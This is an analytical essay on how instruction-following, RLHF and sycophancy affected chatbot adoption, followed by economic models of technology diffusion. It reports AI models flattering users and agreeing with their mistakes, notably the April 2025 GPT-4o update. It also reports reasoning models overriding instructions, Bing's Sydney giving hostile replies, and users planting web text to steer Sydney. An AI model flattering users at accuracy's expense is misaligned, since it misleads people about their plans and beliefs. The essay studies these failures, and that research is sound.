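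The study has limits as evidence about adoption. The raters judged answers to other people's prompts, and none of them had to decide whether to use or pay for the product. They were mostly English speakers in the United States and South-East Asia, and pairs of raters agreed on the better answer only about 73 per cent of the time. But a separate group of raters who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, and the results also held for prompts that customers had written for the original GPT-3.

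The kind of instructions a model is trained on also matters, because a model that learns to follow researchers' instructions may not follow customers' instructions well. Ouyang and colleagues trained two other versions of GPT-3 on large public collections of academic language tasks, with an instruction attached to each task. The raters preferred InstructGPT to one of these versions 78 per cent of the time and to the other 79 per cent of the time.

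### How well models follow instructions now

Human preference is the measure closest to what a user cares about, but it doesn't show whether a rater chose an answer for following the request, being correct, or being flattering, any of which may be the reason. Raters' preference for flattery is one source of sycophancy. Ratings are also slow and expensive to collect, and hard to reproduce.

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, avoided these problems by testing only instructions that a simple program can check. Their test, IFEval, has 541 prompts and 25 types of instruction, such as a minimum number of words, a required keyword or a ban on commas. A prompt with several instructions counts as a success only if the model follows all of them. In 2023, GPT-4 followed 83.6 per cent of the individual instructions but succeeded on only 76.9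 per cent of the prompts.

Checking even such simple rules takes some judgement. If the user wants an email to end with a certain sentence and the model puts that sentence in bold, a strict check fails the response because of the formatting marks. Zhou and colleagues therefore also reported a looser score, which ignores such marks and allows for an opening line like "Sure, here it is". GPT-4's score rose to 79.3 per cent on this looser measure.

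IFEval soon stopped distinguishing between models. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) reported in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that some models with only two billion parameters scored above 80 per cent. They suspected that developers had trained their models on the test's 25 types of instruction, and wrote a new test, IFBench, with 58 types that were new to the models. One requires a response to contain two statements for every question. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did well on IFEval, scored below 50 per cent on IFBench, so high IFEval scores had partly reflected practice at that test.

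Scores on IFBench have since risen. The best result in November 2026 was 83.3 per cent, by xAI's Grok 4.3, according to *IFBench Benchmark*, a page from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis. The top score had risen only 0.4 percentage points since May, when it was 82.9 per cent.

Models with equal general capability can score very differently on IFBench. Ai2 (2026), the research institute that built the test, compared its results with Artificial Analysis's index of general capability. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 both had 57 points on the index, but Gemini scored 77.1 per cent on IFBench and Claude no more than 58.6. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that developers put most of their post-training effort into coding and tool use, and that precise instruction-following rarely improves as a by-product.

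Yet Claude models are popular with paying businesses, according to Ramp's spending data. Customers evidently put up with a model that sometimes miscounts sentences if it is good at work they value. IFBench measures how well a model follows exact rules, which is only part of doing what a user wants.

Models have more room to improve on harder, more realistic tests. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) spread up to three checkable requirements over a conversation of four to ten user messages, then tested whether the final answer met them all. No task was impossible, since a strong model had solved each one at least once in eight attempts. Of the 14 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, meeting every requirement in 48.4 per cent of tasks. The average was 25.1 per cent. The paper did not test the newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

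In ComplexIF, most models succeeded only about a third as often when given three requirements at once as when given one. If a user asks for a cover letter under 200 words that mentions two job titles and avoids the word "passionate", today's models will write a good letter, but they may well miss one of the conditions, so the user has to check. The length of the conversation made no measurable difference, and models broke early requirements no more often than recent ones.

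In the second part of ComplexIF, another model judges open-ended requirements such as tone or audience. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on this part, although it did not lead on the checkable rules. Replacing one judge with another moved the scores by 5 to 9 points but hardly changed the ranking of the models.

### When the two abilities pull apart

Training a model to reason can make it worse at following instructions. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 reasoning models on mathematics problems with added rules about length, language and format. The best, Qwen3-14B, obeyed all the rules in 50.7 per cent of cases. A model with 70 billion parameters did slightly worse than one with four billion. In pairs of models built on the same base, the version trained for reasoning followed instructions less well than the ordinary assistant.

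Most models also solved fewer problems when they had to follow the rules. One small DeepSeek model's score fell from 52.9 to 31.7 per cent, although Qwen3-32B's fell by less than three points. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a related fault, in which reasoning models override an unusual instruction and solve the more familiar problem instead.

These results come from open-weight models of early 2025, and the conflict is not inevitable. In ComplexIF, switching on reasoning raised the success rate of Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3 to 37.6 per cent. Still, the two abilities respond to different kinds of training. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) found that training on a smaller set of better examples improved models' knowledge and answer quality, but training on the full set produced the best IFEval scores.

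Since InstructGPT, developers have gained new ways to train instruction-following. They can now use automatic checks, as they do for mathematics and code, without human raters. When Pyatkin and colleagues did this with Tülu, an eight-billion-parameter model, its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 per cent and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. Developers also use language models to judge less clear-cut requirements against a written list of criteria for each request.

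Rewards of this kind can make a model too literal. If a user asks for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice, models trained on checkable rewards tend to follow the rule but produce a poor recipe, whereas most models write a usable recipe that breaks the rule. The Tülu model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3 as it followed instructions more closely. Pyatkin and colleagues suggested adding a reward based on human preference to balance instruction-following with response quality.

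### The launch of ChatGPT

ChatGPT's rapid adoption is hard to attribute to capability, instruction-following or access alone because OpenAI improved all three at once. The underlying GPT-3.5 model was more capable than GPT-3, OpenAI had used RLHF to make it a conversational assistant, and anyone could use it for free in a chat window. Analysts at UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its release.

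That same month, Paul Christiano defended this work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He had worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 and later led its language-model team. Some people in AI safety argued that RLHF had brought dangerous AI closer by making models more useful and profitable. Christiano replied that it was "just not that important to the bottom line". He thought that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that someone else would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially.

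Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He argued that RLHF had removed a bottleneck to commercial use, because it was "approximately the only difference" between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which had been available for well over a year without comparable success. He also doubted that someone else would soon have done the same, because no other laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system. He excluded Anthropic from this comparison because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, mainly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft.

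Christiano gave three other reasons for ChatGPT's success. OpenAI had trained it to talk directly with the end user, while its earlier models were meant for developers. Many more people could easily try it. And the public had not noticed how good language models had become since GPT-3, or even how good GPT-3 was, so ChatGPT came as a shock. He thought the public would have noticed soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

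Habryka's claim of an "only difference" was too strong. Christiano pointed out that between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the base models had improved significantly and OpenAI had introduced InstructGPT. Instruction-tuned models had also been on sale through the API since 2021 without taking off the way ChatGPT did, which is further evidence against Habryka's claim.

But that history does not settle the argument about RLHF itself. Christiano said that text-davinci-002, an API model from before ChatGPT, was produced by supervised training, and its successor, text-davinci-003, by reinforcement learning. Customers used both through the same interface, so comparing them nearly isolates the effect of the last step of RLHF. He had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest improvement.

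Two users in the discussion had tried both ChatGPT and an older model. One had tried to hold interesting conversations with text-davinci-002 and found the results unimpressive, then used ChatGPT on the day of its release and thought it much better at dialogue. The other had experimented with GPT-3 the month before and found the two interfaces about equally convenient. For that user, the big change was that ChatGPT kept track of a longer conversation. These are only two people, both unusually interested in AI, but they already had access to the older models, so easier access can't explain why they were impressed.

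### How much the launch mattered

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about money than it first seemed. Habryka estimated total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, including spending inside large companies such as Google. An extra $10 billion would increase that total by 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano had been thinking of a much narrower category, and said he would probably accept the figure on Habryka's definition.

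They still disagreed about how much the money would speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Christiano estimated that the ChatGPT release would make AGI arrive one to four weeks sooner. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the extra money would go more directly into building AGI than most AI investment does, perhaps making each dollar three to five times as harmful. He also gave some weight to the chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

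Both ranges are informal guesses about the launch as a whole. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would be at least four to eight weeks by his figures. Christiano would attribute much less than his one to four weeks to RLHF, because he thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good dialogue.

### Sydney as a test

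Microsoft's release of a chatbot in its search engine Bing in February 2023 provided some evidence on that point. The chatbot, known by its internal name, Sydney, soon became notorious for hostile and erratic replies. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka treated this as a natural experiment. He reasoned that if Branwen was right, the next best method had produced a chatbot that was not commercially viable, and he predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix it.

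The comparison has several weaknesses. Outsiders did not know how Microsoft had trained the model. Another participant argued that even if Microsoft had used supervised training, it had done so badly. Sydney often repeated itself, but text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA did not, even though their developers had not used RLHF. Habryka accepted that poor training data was a plausible explanation, but remained sceptical and offered to bet on the outcome. Sydney could also search the web, and some users planted text on web pages to steer its replies. They could not do this to ChatGPT, which had no web search at the time.

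Sydney weakens one of Christiano's arguments. The comparisons he relied on measured the quality of a model's typical answers, but a company releasing a chatbot to the public worries at least as much about its worst answers, because a few of them can end up in the newspapers. One commenter guessed that RLHF improved good answers only modestly but did more to prevent bad ones. If so, better post-training may have helped ChatGPT spread partly by making OpenAI willing to offer it to everyone. Instruction-following would then affect adoption partly through access, and the two causes would be hard to separate even in principle.

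### What would have separated the causes

A good experiment would have varied capability, instruction-following and access independently. OpenAI could have prepared three versions each of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, one with no post-training, one with supervised training only, and one with full RLHF. Offering all six models both in a free chat window and through the paid API would have given 12 products. OpenAI would have launched each product in a random selection of similar cities, then counted how many people tried it and how many still used it two months later. Randomizing by city would have worked better than randomizing by person, because much of ChatGPT's early growth came from people telling each other about it.

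The actual releases cover only a few of the 12 combinations:

| Release | Base model | Post-training | Access | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | GPT-3 | None | API, by application | Tens of thousands of developers in nine months |
| InstructGPT, 2021–22 | GPT-3 | Human demonstrations and rankings | API | No comparable surge |
| text-davinci-002, 2022 | GPT-3.5 | Supervised | API | No comparable surge |
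| ChatGPT, November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | RLHF | Free chat window | About 100 million monthly users in two months |

The first three rows show that better models and better instruction-following did not bring mass use while people had to go through a developer interface. Easy access was therefore necessary for growth as fast as ChatGPT's. The table does not show whether easy access would have been enough, because it has no row for a free chat window with an older model or one worse at following instructions. A chat window on the original GPT-3 might have attracted many users and lost them within about a week, because the model could respond to a request for a story with a list of other stories to write.

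It may also be a mistake to look for each cause's share, because the shares can add up to more than 100 per cent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a free chat window leads 100 million people to try a product, while an API leads only one million to try it. A well-trained model keeps 30 per cent of them, and an untrained one keeps 3 per cent. With both the chat window and the training, the product has 30 million users. Without the training it would have three million, so the training accounts for 90 per cent of the users. Without the chat window it would have 300,000, so the chat window accounts for 99 per cent.

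Christiano had complained that if everything in AI got as much credit as Habryka gave to ChatGPT, the credits would add up to far more than the total. They should exceed the total when causes multiply each other, as they do here, and Christiano later granted that effect sizes need not sum to 100 per cent. Habryka could therefore be right that ChatGPT would have flopped without RLHF, even if Christiano was also right that RLHF had achieved little until OpenAI used it in a free chat interface.

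## When pleasing users differs from serving them

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to find the weak points in her plan to open a bakery, and the plan leaves out the cost of staff. The chatbot could praise the plan and suggest names for the shop, or it could point out that she has forgotten the wages. Only the second answer does what she asked. She may well enjoy the first one more when she reads it, but a year later she would rather have had the second.

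For most requests, the answer a user asks for is also the one they like when they read it and would endorse later. These differ mainly when the truth is unwelcome, and following instructions doesn't always help. If the woman had asked only for encouragement, a chatbot that followed her instructions would have praised the plan, and she could still have lost her savings.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Developers can learn what users like within seconds from a thumbs-up button, but they have to wait a year to learn what users would endorse by then, and few users come back to report it.

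### How ratings can teach a model to agree

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when RLHF makes a model agree more often with users' mistakes. In the ideal case, training changes the probability of each answer y to a prompt x as follows:

π_new(y | x) = π_old(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z

Here r is the reward model's score for the answer, β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the old model (as in InstructGPT), and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Agreement becomes more common if e^(r/β) is higher on average for agreeing answers than for corrections.

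For example, suppose a model agrees with a certain mistake 30 per cent of the time, and agreeing answers always score one point higher than corrections. With a penalty of β = 1, training raises the rate of agreement to 54 per cent. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.5, it rises to 76 per cent. But if the model were confident in the correct answer and agreed only 1 per cent of the time at the start, training with β = 1 would raise the rate to less than 3 per cent.

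Shapira and colleagues tested how often agreeing with a user's mistake scores higher than correcting it. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, and the correcting answers scored higher on the rest. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on the first group of prompts and less common on the second.

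Raters may prefer answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues suspect that this bias is stronger when people rate answers to their own questions, but did not test this. That would matter for ChatGPT's thumbs-up button, which collects ratings from the person who asked.

Choosing models by how often users return can have a similar effect, even without ratings. If a developer tests several versions of a model on users and keeps the one that brings the most people back, an agreeable version can win because people enjoy it. Frequent use also may not mean that a product serves people well. In research with OpenAI, MIT Media Lab found that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day tended to have worse outcomes, although this may be because unhappy people use it more.

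### The April 2025 update

OpenAI used both ratings and return visits when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had also changed memory and other features. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

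The checks before release gave conflicting results. Automated tests generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, comparing a small group of users given the new version with users of the old one, and the group seemed to like the update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports, citing four employees, that these users were also more likely to come back daily. But some of the expert testers who chat with each model before launch said that it felt slightly off. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said it was too eager to validate users and keep the conversation going. None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the users' response and released the update on 24 and 25 April.

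Complaints began at once. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

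The A/B test recorded how ordinary users behaved in their own conversations, while the complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, some of whom were deliberately provoking absurd answers. A model can bring more people back each day and still embarrass its developer when users share their conversations with each other. However, the employees gave no figure for the increase in return visits, and the full release lasted only a few days, too short to show whether people would have tired of the flattery.

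The rollback did not remove the problem, because OpenAI returned to a March version that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also described as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company wanted to avoid going back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Users who wanted those gains therefore had to accept the flattery too.

Some evidence also suggests that training on users' preferences made GPT-4o more popular without making it more capable. OpenAI showed ChatGPT users pairs of answers millions of times and trained the model on their choices. Versions with a lot of this training improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in ziyunli's notes, *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*. Yet people inside the company credited GPT-4o with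 large jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025, according to another Wall Street Journal report, which To Vima republished. OpenAI was improving other parts of ChatGPT at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the growth came from how the model answered.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and better at handling signs of mental distress. Some users said it was colder and they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon gave paying subscribers access to GPT-4o again. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

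OpenAI permanently withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. By then, the model had featured in lawsuits over harm to users. OpenAI (2026) said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated to be about 100,000 people. More than 20,000 people signed petitions about the withdrawal. One protester, a former family therapist, said her AI persona had made her feel affirmed and understood.

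The figure of 0.1 per cent probably understates how many people wanted to keep the model, because by then only subscribers paying at least $20 a month could use it, and they had to select it from a menu for each new chat. The protests show that some users are strongly attached to a particular model, but not that flattery is the reason. OpenAI said that users valued GPT-4o for its warmth and for help with creative ideas, and a warm answer can still correct a mistake.

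OpenAI says feedback from this small group directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so it also affected what everyone else got. The company added settings for warmth and enthusiasm as well.

### Experiments on flattery and the wish to return

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people want to return to a chatbot that takes their side, in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being in a dispute where readers of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either defended or criticised them. In the third, 800 participants talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives.

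Afterwards, participants rated on a seven-point scale how likely they were to use the same source for similar questions. Those who had received the sycophantic replies gave ratings 0.83, 0.96 and 0.61 points higher in the three experiments, and the increase in the live chat was 13 per cent. Participants also rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality. But those who received them became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or repair the relationship.

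The first experiment also varied the tone of the replies. A friendly, human-like style did not significantly affect whether people wanted to return, but taking their side did. Developers might therefore be able to make a chatbot warm without making it sycophantic, although people who choose a chatbot for company may care more about tone than participants in an experiment on disputes.

These results probably exaggerate how much flattery helps against an ordinary accurate model. In the live experiment in their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiment therefore compared approval with disapproval, with no neutral option. Participants also only predicted their own behaviour, after a single session.

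In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 people to discuss a personal problem briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without telling them which was which. When asked which one they most wanted to continue with, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected if style made no difference. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

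In a longer experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to one of the three chatbots or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. People with the sycophantic version felt increasingly understood by it and became almost as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They spent as much time with others as people with the neutral version did, but were less satisfied with their real social contacts (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

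Dropout rates did not differ significantly between the chatbots. Dropout measures actual behaviour, but here it is a poor test of whether flattery keeps customers, because the researchers paid participants and gave them a $10 bonus for completing every session.

Other studies that record whether people keep using a chatbot do not isolate the effect of flattery. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) reports that 18 participants left a six-week trial of exercise-coaching chatbots early. Nine had the version without empathy, six had the standard version and three had the empathetic one. With so few departures, this difference could easily be due to chance. Empathy also differs from flattery, since an empathetic coach can still tell someone that they need to walk more.

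*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, for about a year. Of the 439 who answered the second survey, 331 still used chatbots, and continued use for companionship predicted lower well-being. But 743 of the original participants never answered again, and they may have been more likely to stop using chatbots. The employees' account of OpenAI's A/B test remains the most direct evidence that a more flattering model brings people back.

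### The case that flattery loses users

Flattery can also make a chatbot less useful. In online discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy, some users complained that its feedback became meaningless once it would validate any position, according to *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026). Some lost motivation when they realised their confidence in their work rested on flattery. Others valued the support, and a few defended it, citing principles of psychotherapy.

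Developers also have reasons to limit sycophancy. Before the April update, OpenAI had warned in its published rules for its models that sycophancy "erodes trust", as Fortune noted. After the update, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to block releases over behavioural problems even when A/B tests looked good. Anthropic developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

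Sales figures are only weak evidence that flattery drives customers away. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) describes OpenAI missing several monthly sales targets after Anthropic gained ground in coding and business markets. Customers in those markets need correct work, so flattery might put them off, but they may have switched because Anthropic's models were better at coding.

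The problem was still common in the eleven models that Cheng and colleagues tested, which included GPT-4o and GPT-5. The models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. They also sided with the writer in 51 per cent of disputes where forum readers had found the writer at fault. The models had to choose between two verdicts in that test, so random guessing would have produced about the same result, and some of the errors may reflect poor judgement more than flattery. The researchers ran the tests between March and August 2025, so the results provide little evidence about later models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

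### Which uses reward accuracy

Whether users reward accuracy depends largely on how soon they find out that an answer was wrong. Programmers can find out quickly by running the code, and accountants by checking whether the totals agree. In business, the person who pays for a model is often not the person who uses it, and a manager who buys a tool to process invoices gains nothing from answers that flatter the clerk using it.

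Users who get pleasing but bad personal advice may never find out that it was bad. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the chatbot might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. The most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but rates were higher in topics such as relationships and lifestyle. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion got more thumbs-up than average.

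Ratings fell well below average when users had acted on Claude's value judgements or sent messages it had scripted, and some of these users immediately expressed regret to Claude. But ratings did not fall when users had adopted false beliefs. Most of those users went on believing them, and people can only mark down an answer for being wrong if they discover that it was.

Users reward accuracy most in work that someone checks, such as software and data processing. They reward agreement more when they seek companionship, advice about conflicts or opinions on their own ideas. With health questions, users may reward either, because a wrong answer may do harm quickly or go unnoticed for years.

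Developers have good reason to make their models accurate when they compete for business revenue, but more reason to make them agreeable when they compete for daily chatbot visits. OpenAI competes for both, and people often bring work and personal requests to the same chatbot.

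## Mathematical models of how a technology spreads

A better language model might lead people to start using AI sooner, make its use spread faster from person to person, or raise the number who ever use it. Survey figures alone can't separate these effects. Economists and marketing researchers have equations that can in principle do so, though they wrote most of them for products such as seed corn, household appliances and mainframe computers.

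The number of people using a new product usually follows a stretched-out S over time, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. Hall and Khan (2003), in *Adoption of New Technology*, describe two main explanations for this pattern. In contagion models, people adopt because others have, often after hearing about the product from them. In threshold models, each person adopts once the benefit exceeds their own cost. Contagion models are more common, according to the survey *Models of Technology Diffusion*.

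### Contagion models

Let F be the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted. If people adopt only by copying, new adoption needs both users to copy and non-users to do the copying, so its speed depends on F multiplied by 1 − F:

dF/dt = qF(1 − F)

The solution is the logistic curve, F(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−q(t − t₀))), where t₀ is the date when half of the eventual adopters have adopted. The rise from 10 to 90 per cent takes about 4.4/q years, or almost nine years if q is 0.5.

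The logistic curve can't explain how adoption starts, because when nobody uses a product there is nobody to copy. In 1969 Frank Bass added a second source of adoption:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The number of adopters is M times F, where M is the number of people who will ever adopt, which equals the ceiling times the population. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the yearly rate at which non-users adopt without any influence from users, for instance after seeing an advertisement. The coefficient of imitation, q, measures how much that rate rises as other people adopt. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (2026), a survey of models of this type, notes that a product can fail for lack of early adopters, later ones or both.

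For a typical product, p is about 0.03 and q about 0.38, so non-users adopt at a rate of 3 per cent a year at launch and 22 per cent a year once half of the eventual adopters have adopted (0.03 + 0.38 × 0.5). Growth peaks after ln(q/p)/(p + q) years. The table shows how the peak changes with each part of the equation, starting from an M of 100 million.

| Change | Year of fastest growth | New users a year at the peak |
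|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 11.1 million |
| p doubles to 0.06 | 4.2 | 12.7 million |
| q rises by a third to 0.51 | 5.3 | 14.2 million |
| M rises to 120 million | 6.2 | 13.3 million |

The equation has no term for quality, so a researcher has to decide which parameter a capability gain changes. A launch that makes the news could raise p. Better instruction-following could raise q, since someone who shows a colleague a chatbot is more persuasive if it works on the first try. A model that can do a new kind of job, such as reading old handwriting for a local archive, could raise M.

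A larger M adds adopters without changing when adoption peaks, provided M is larger from the start. If a new AI model raises M partway through, the rate of adoption rises at that point. Suppose 60 million of 100 million eventual users have adopted, and new ones are joining at 10.3 million a year. Then a new AI model makes AI useful to another 20 million people. Half of the eventual users have now adopted, and new ones join at 13.2 million a year, although p and q haven't changed. Someone who assumed M was fixed would conclude that imitation had become stronger.

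### Threshold models

Cabral's *Equilibrium, epidemic and catastrophe* describes a long-unpublished 1969 paper by Paul David that showed how differences among adopters can produce an S-curve. In Hall and Khan's simple version, the values people place on a product follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and its price stays the same or falls. Each person adopts when the product is worth more to them than it costs.

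The arithmetic is the same if everyone gets the same benefit but faces a different cost, which can include the time it takes to learn the product as well as its price. The share who adopt is then

F = Φ((b − m)/s)

where b is the benefit, m the average cost, s the standard deviation of costs, and Φ the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given point.

If 16 per cent of people have adopted, the benefit is one standard deviation below the average cost. Raising the benefit by half a standard deviation brings adoption to 31 per cent, and three more gains of the same size bring it to 50, 69 and 84 per cent. The four gains add 15, 19, 19 and 15 percentage points. A gain of the same size would add only nine points if it started from 84 per cent or ended at 16 per cent.

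Equal gains in capability therefore increase adoption most in the middle. A developer that judged its models by how many new users they brought in would undervalue early and late advances. In this mathematical model, a price cut has the same effect as an equal increase in benefit.

In a contagion model, use of a product that has stopped improving keeps growing as people copy each other. In a threshold model, growth stops once everyone whose benefit exceeds their cost has adopted the product, unless the price falls. The threshold model therefore assumes that improvement drives adoption, so a good fit to the data is weak evidence that it does.

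People may also delay adopting a technology whose benefit already exceeds its cost if they expect something better or cheaper soon and can't recover what they spend now. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) compared forecasts of how many households would install solar panels. A model in which households weighed installing now against installing later had an average error of 16 per cent. The error rose to 43 per cent when households in the model did not consider the future. The Bass model had an error of 47 per cent because the spread of solar panels had not yet taken on an S-shape.

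Waiting to adopt AI makes more sense for a firm that would have to reorganise its work around the current models than for someone buying a chatbot subscription they can cancel after a month.

### Hybrid corn

In *Hybrid Corn*, the classic study of how profit affects adoption, Griliches (1957) fitted logistic curves to the spread of hybrid corn across American states and farming districts. Each curve described the spread in one area with three numbers: when it began, how fast it went, and the share of corn land that hybrids finally covered. Profitability helped to explain all three.

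Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, dated the start of adoption in an area to when hybrids covered 10 per cent of its corn land. Parts of Iowa reached that level in 1936, and parts of Alabama only after 1948. The gap arose mainly because breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each region and seed companies entered first where they expected the most profit, rather than because southern farmers were reluctant.

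Once good seed was available, farmers switched faster where they gained more from it. Hybrids yielded about 15 to 20 per cent more than the older varieties almost everywhere. That meant an extra 7.5 to 10 bushels an acre on land that had produced 50, but only 3 to 4 on land that had produced 20. In the areas with the fastest uptake, the share of corn land planted with hybrids rose from 12 to 88 per cent in about four years.

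The ceilings followed the same pattern. By 1959 hybrids covered almost all the corn land in most of the Corn Belt, while the South was moving towards 70 to 80 per cent. In the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, the share had settled at 30 to 60 per cent, because hybrids paid off only on better or irrigated land. Griliches pointed out that better hybrids would raise these ceilings.

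A language model can likewise be worth different amounts to different users. If a coding tool saves every programmer 15 per cent of their time, a firm with 200 programmers gains much more than a firm with two, and has more reason to adopt it early. Griliches found the same for farms, where the number of acres planted with corn helped explain the speed of adoption.

The effect of profit on adoption was hard to separate from other causes, because poor farmers tended to have poor corn land. Griliches admitted this, but pointed to the western edge of the Corn Belt, where adoption was slow although the farmers weren't especially poor. The logistic curve also makes adoption depend only on time. In *Introduction to "R&D and Productivity"*, Griliches (1998) recalled being unhappy with this and said he had tried a model in his thesis in which rising yields and falling prices were the main drivers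 of adoption. A similar model of AI adoption would use measures of capability and price instead of time.

Griliches also suggested that farmers needed less time to notice a large advantage than a small one. Young (2016), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, put a similar idea into an equation for people who adopt only when other users' results have convinced them. On average, the number of results a person needs to hear about is roughly

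n = τ(c − μ₀) / (μ − c)

where c is the person's cost, μ₀ the benefit they expect at first, μ the true average benefit, and τ how firmly they hold their first opinion. For example, suppose using a chatbot costs someone $20 a month in money and effort, they expect $15 of benefit, and τ is 10. If the true benefit is $25, they need to hear about ten results. If a better model raises it to $30, they need only five. The improvement also makes the chatbot worthwhile for people whose cost is between $25 and $30, so it speeds up adoption and raises the ceiling too.

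### Successive generations

Bass's equation describes a single product, but developers replace their language models every few months. Norton and Bass (1987) dealt with this problem for earlier technologies in *A Diffusion Theory Model of Adoption and Substitution for Successive Generations*. With two generations, the numbers of users are

- old generation: M₁F₁(1 − F₂)
- new generation: F₂(M₂ + M₁F₁)

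Each F follows a Bass curve, and F₂ starts from zero when the new generation launches. M₂ includes only the extra people the new generation could attract to the technology. The two lines add up to M₁F₁ + M₂F₂, so the new generation adds to total use only through M₂ and takes the rest of its users from the old one.

Suppose that M₁ is 100 million, M₂ is 20 million, F₁ is 60 per cent and F₂ is 50 per cent. The new generation has 40 million users and the old one has 30 million. Without the new generation, the old one would have had 60 million, so the launch has increased the total number of users by 10 million. Of the new generation's other 30 million users, some used the old generation first and others skipped it. The original model does not distinguish the two groups, but *A Generalized Norton–Bass Model for Multigeneration Diffusion* does.

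The model suits AI in some ways, since many people who try a new release already used an older one. But marketing researchers have generally found that p and q stay about the same from one generation to the next, and AI doesn't fit this pattern. It took years for half of Americans to start using AI, whereas customers of OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models, move nearly all their paid use of Anthropic models to the newest one within two months, according to Epoch AI. To switch, a software developer may only need to change the model's name in a program.

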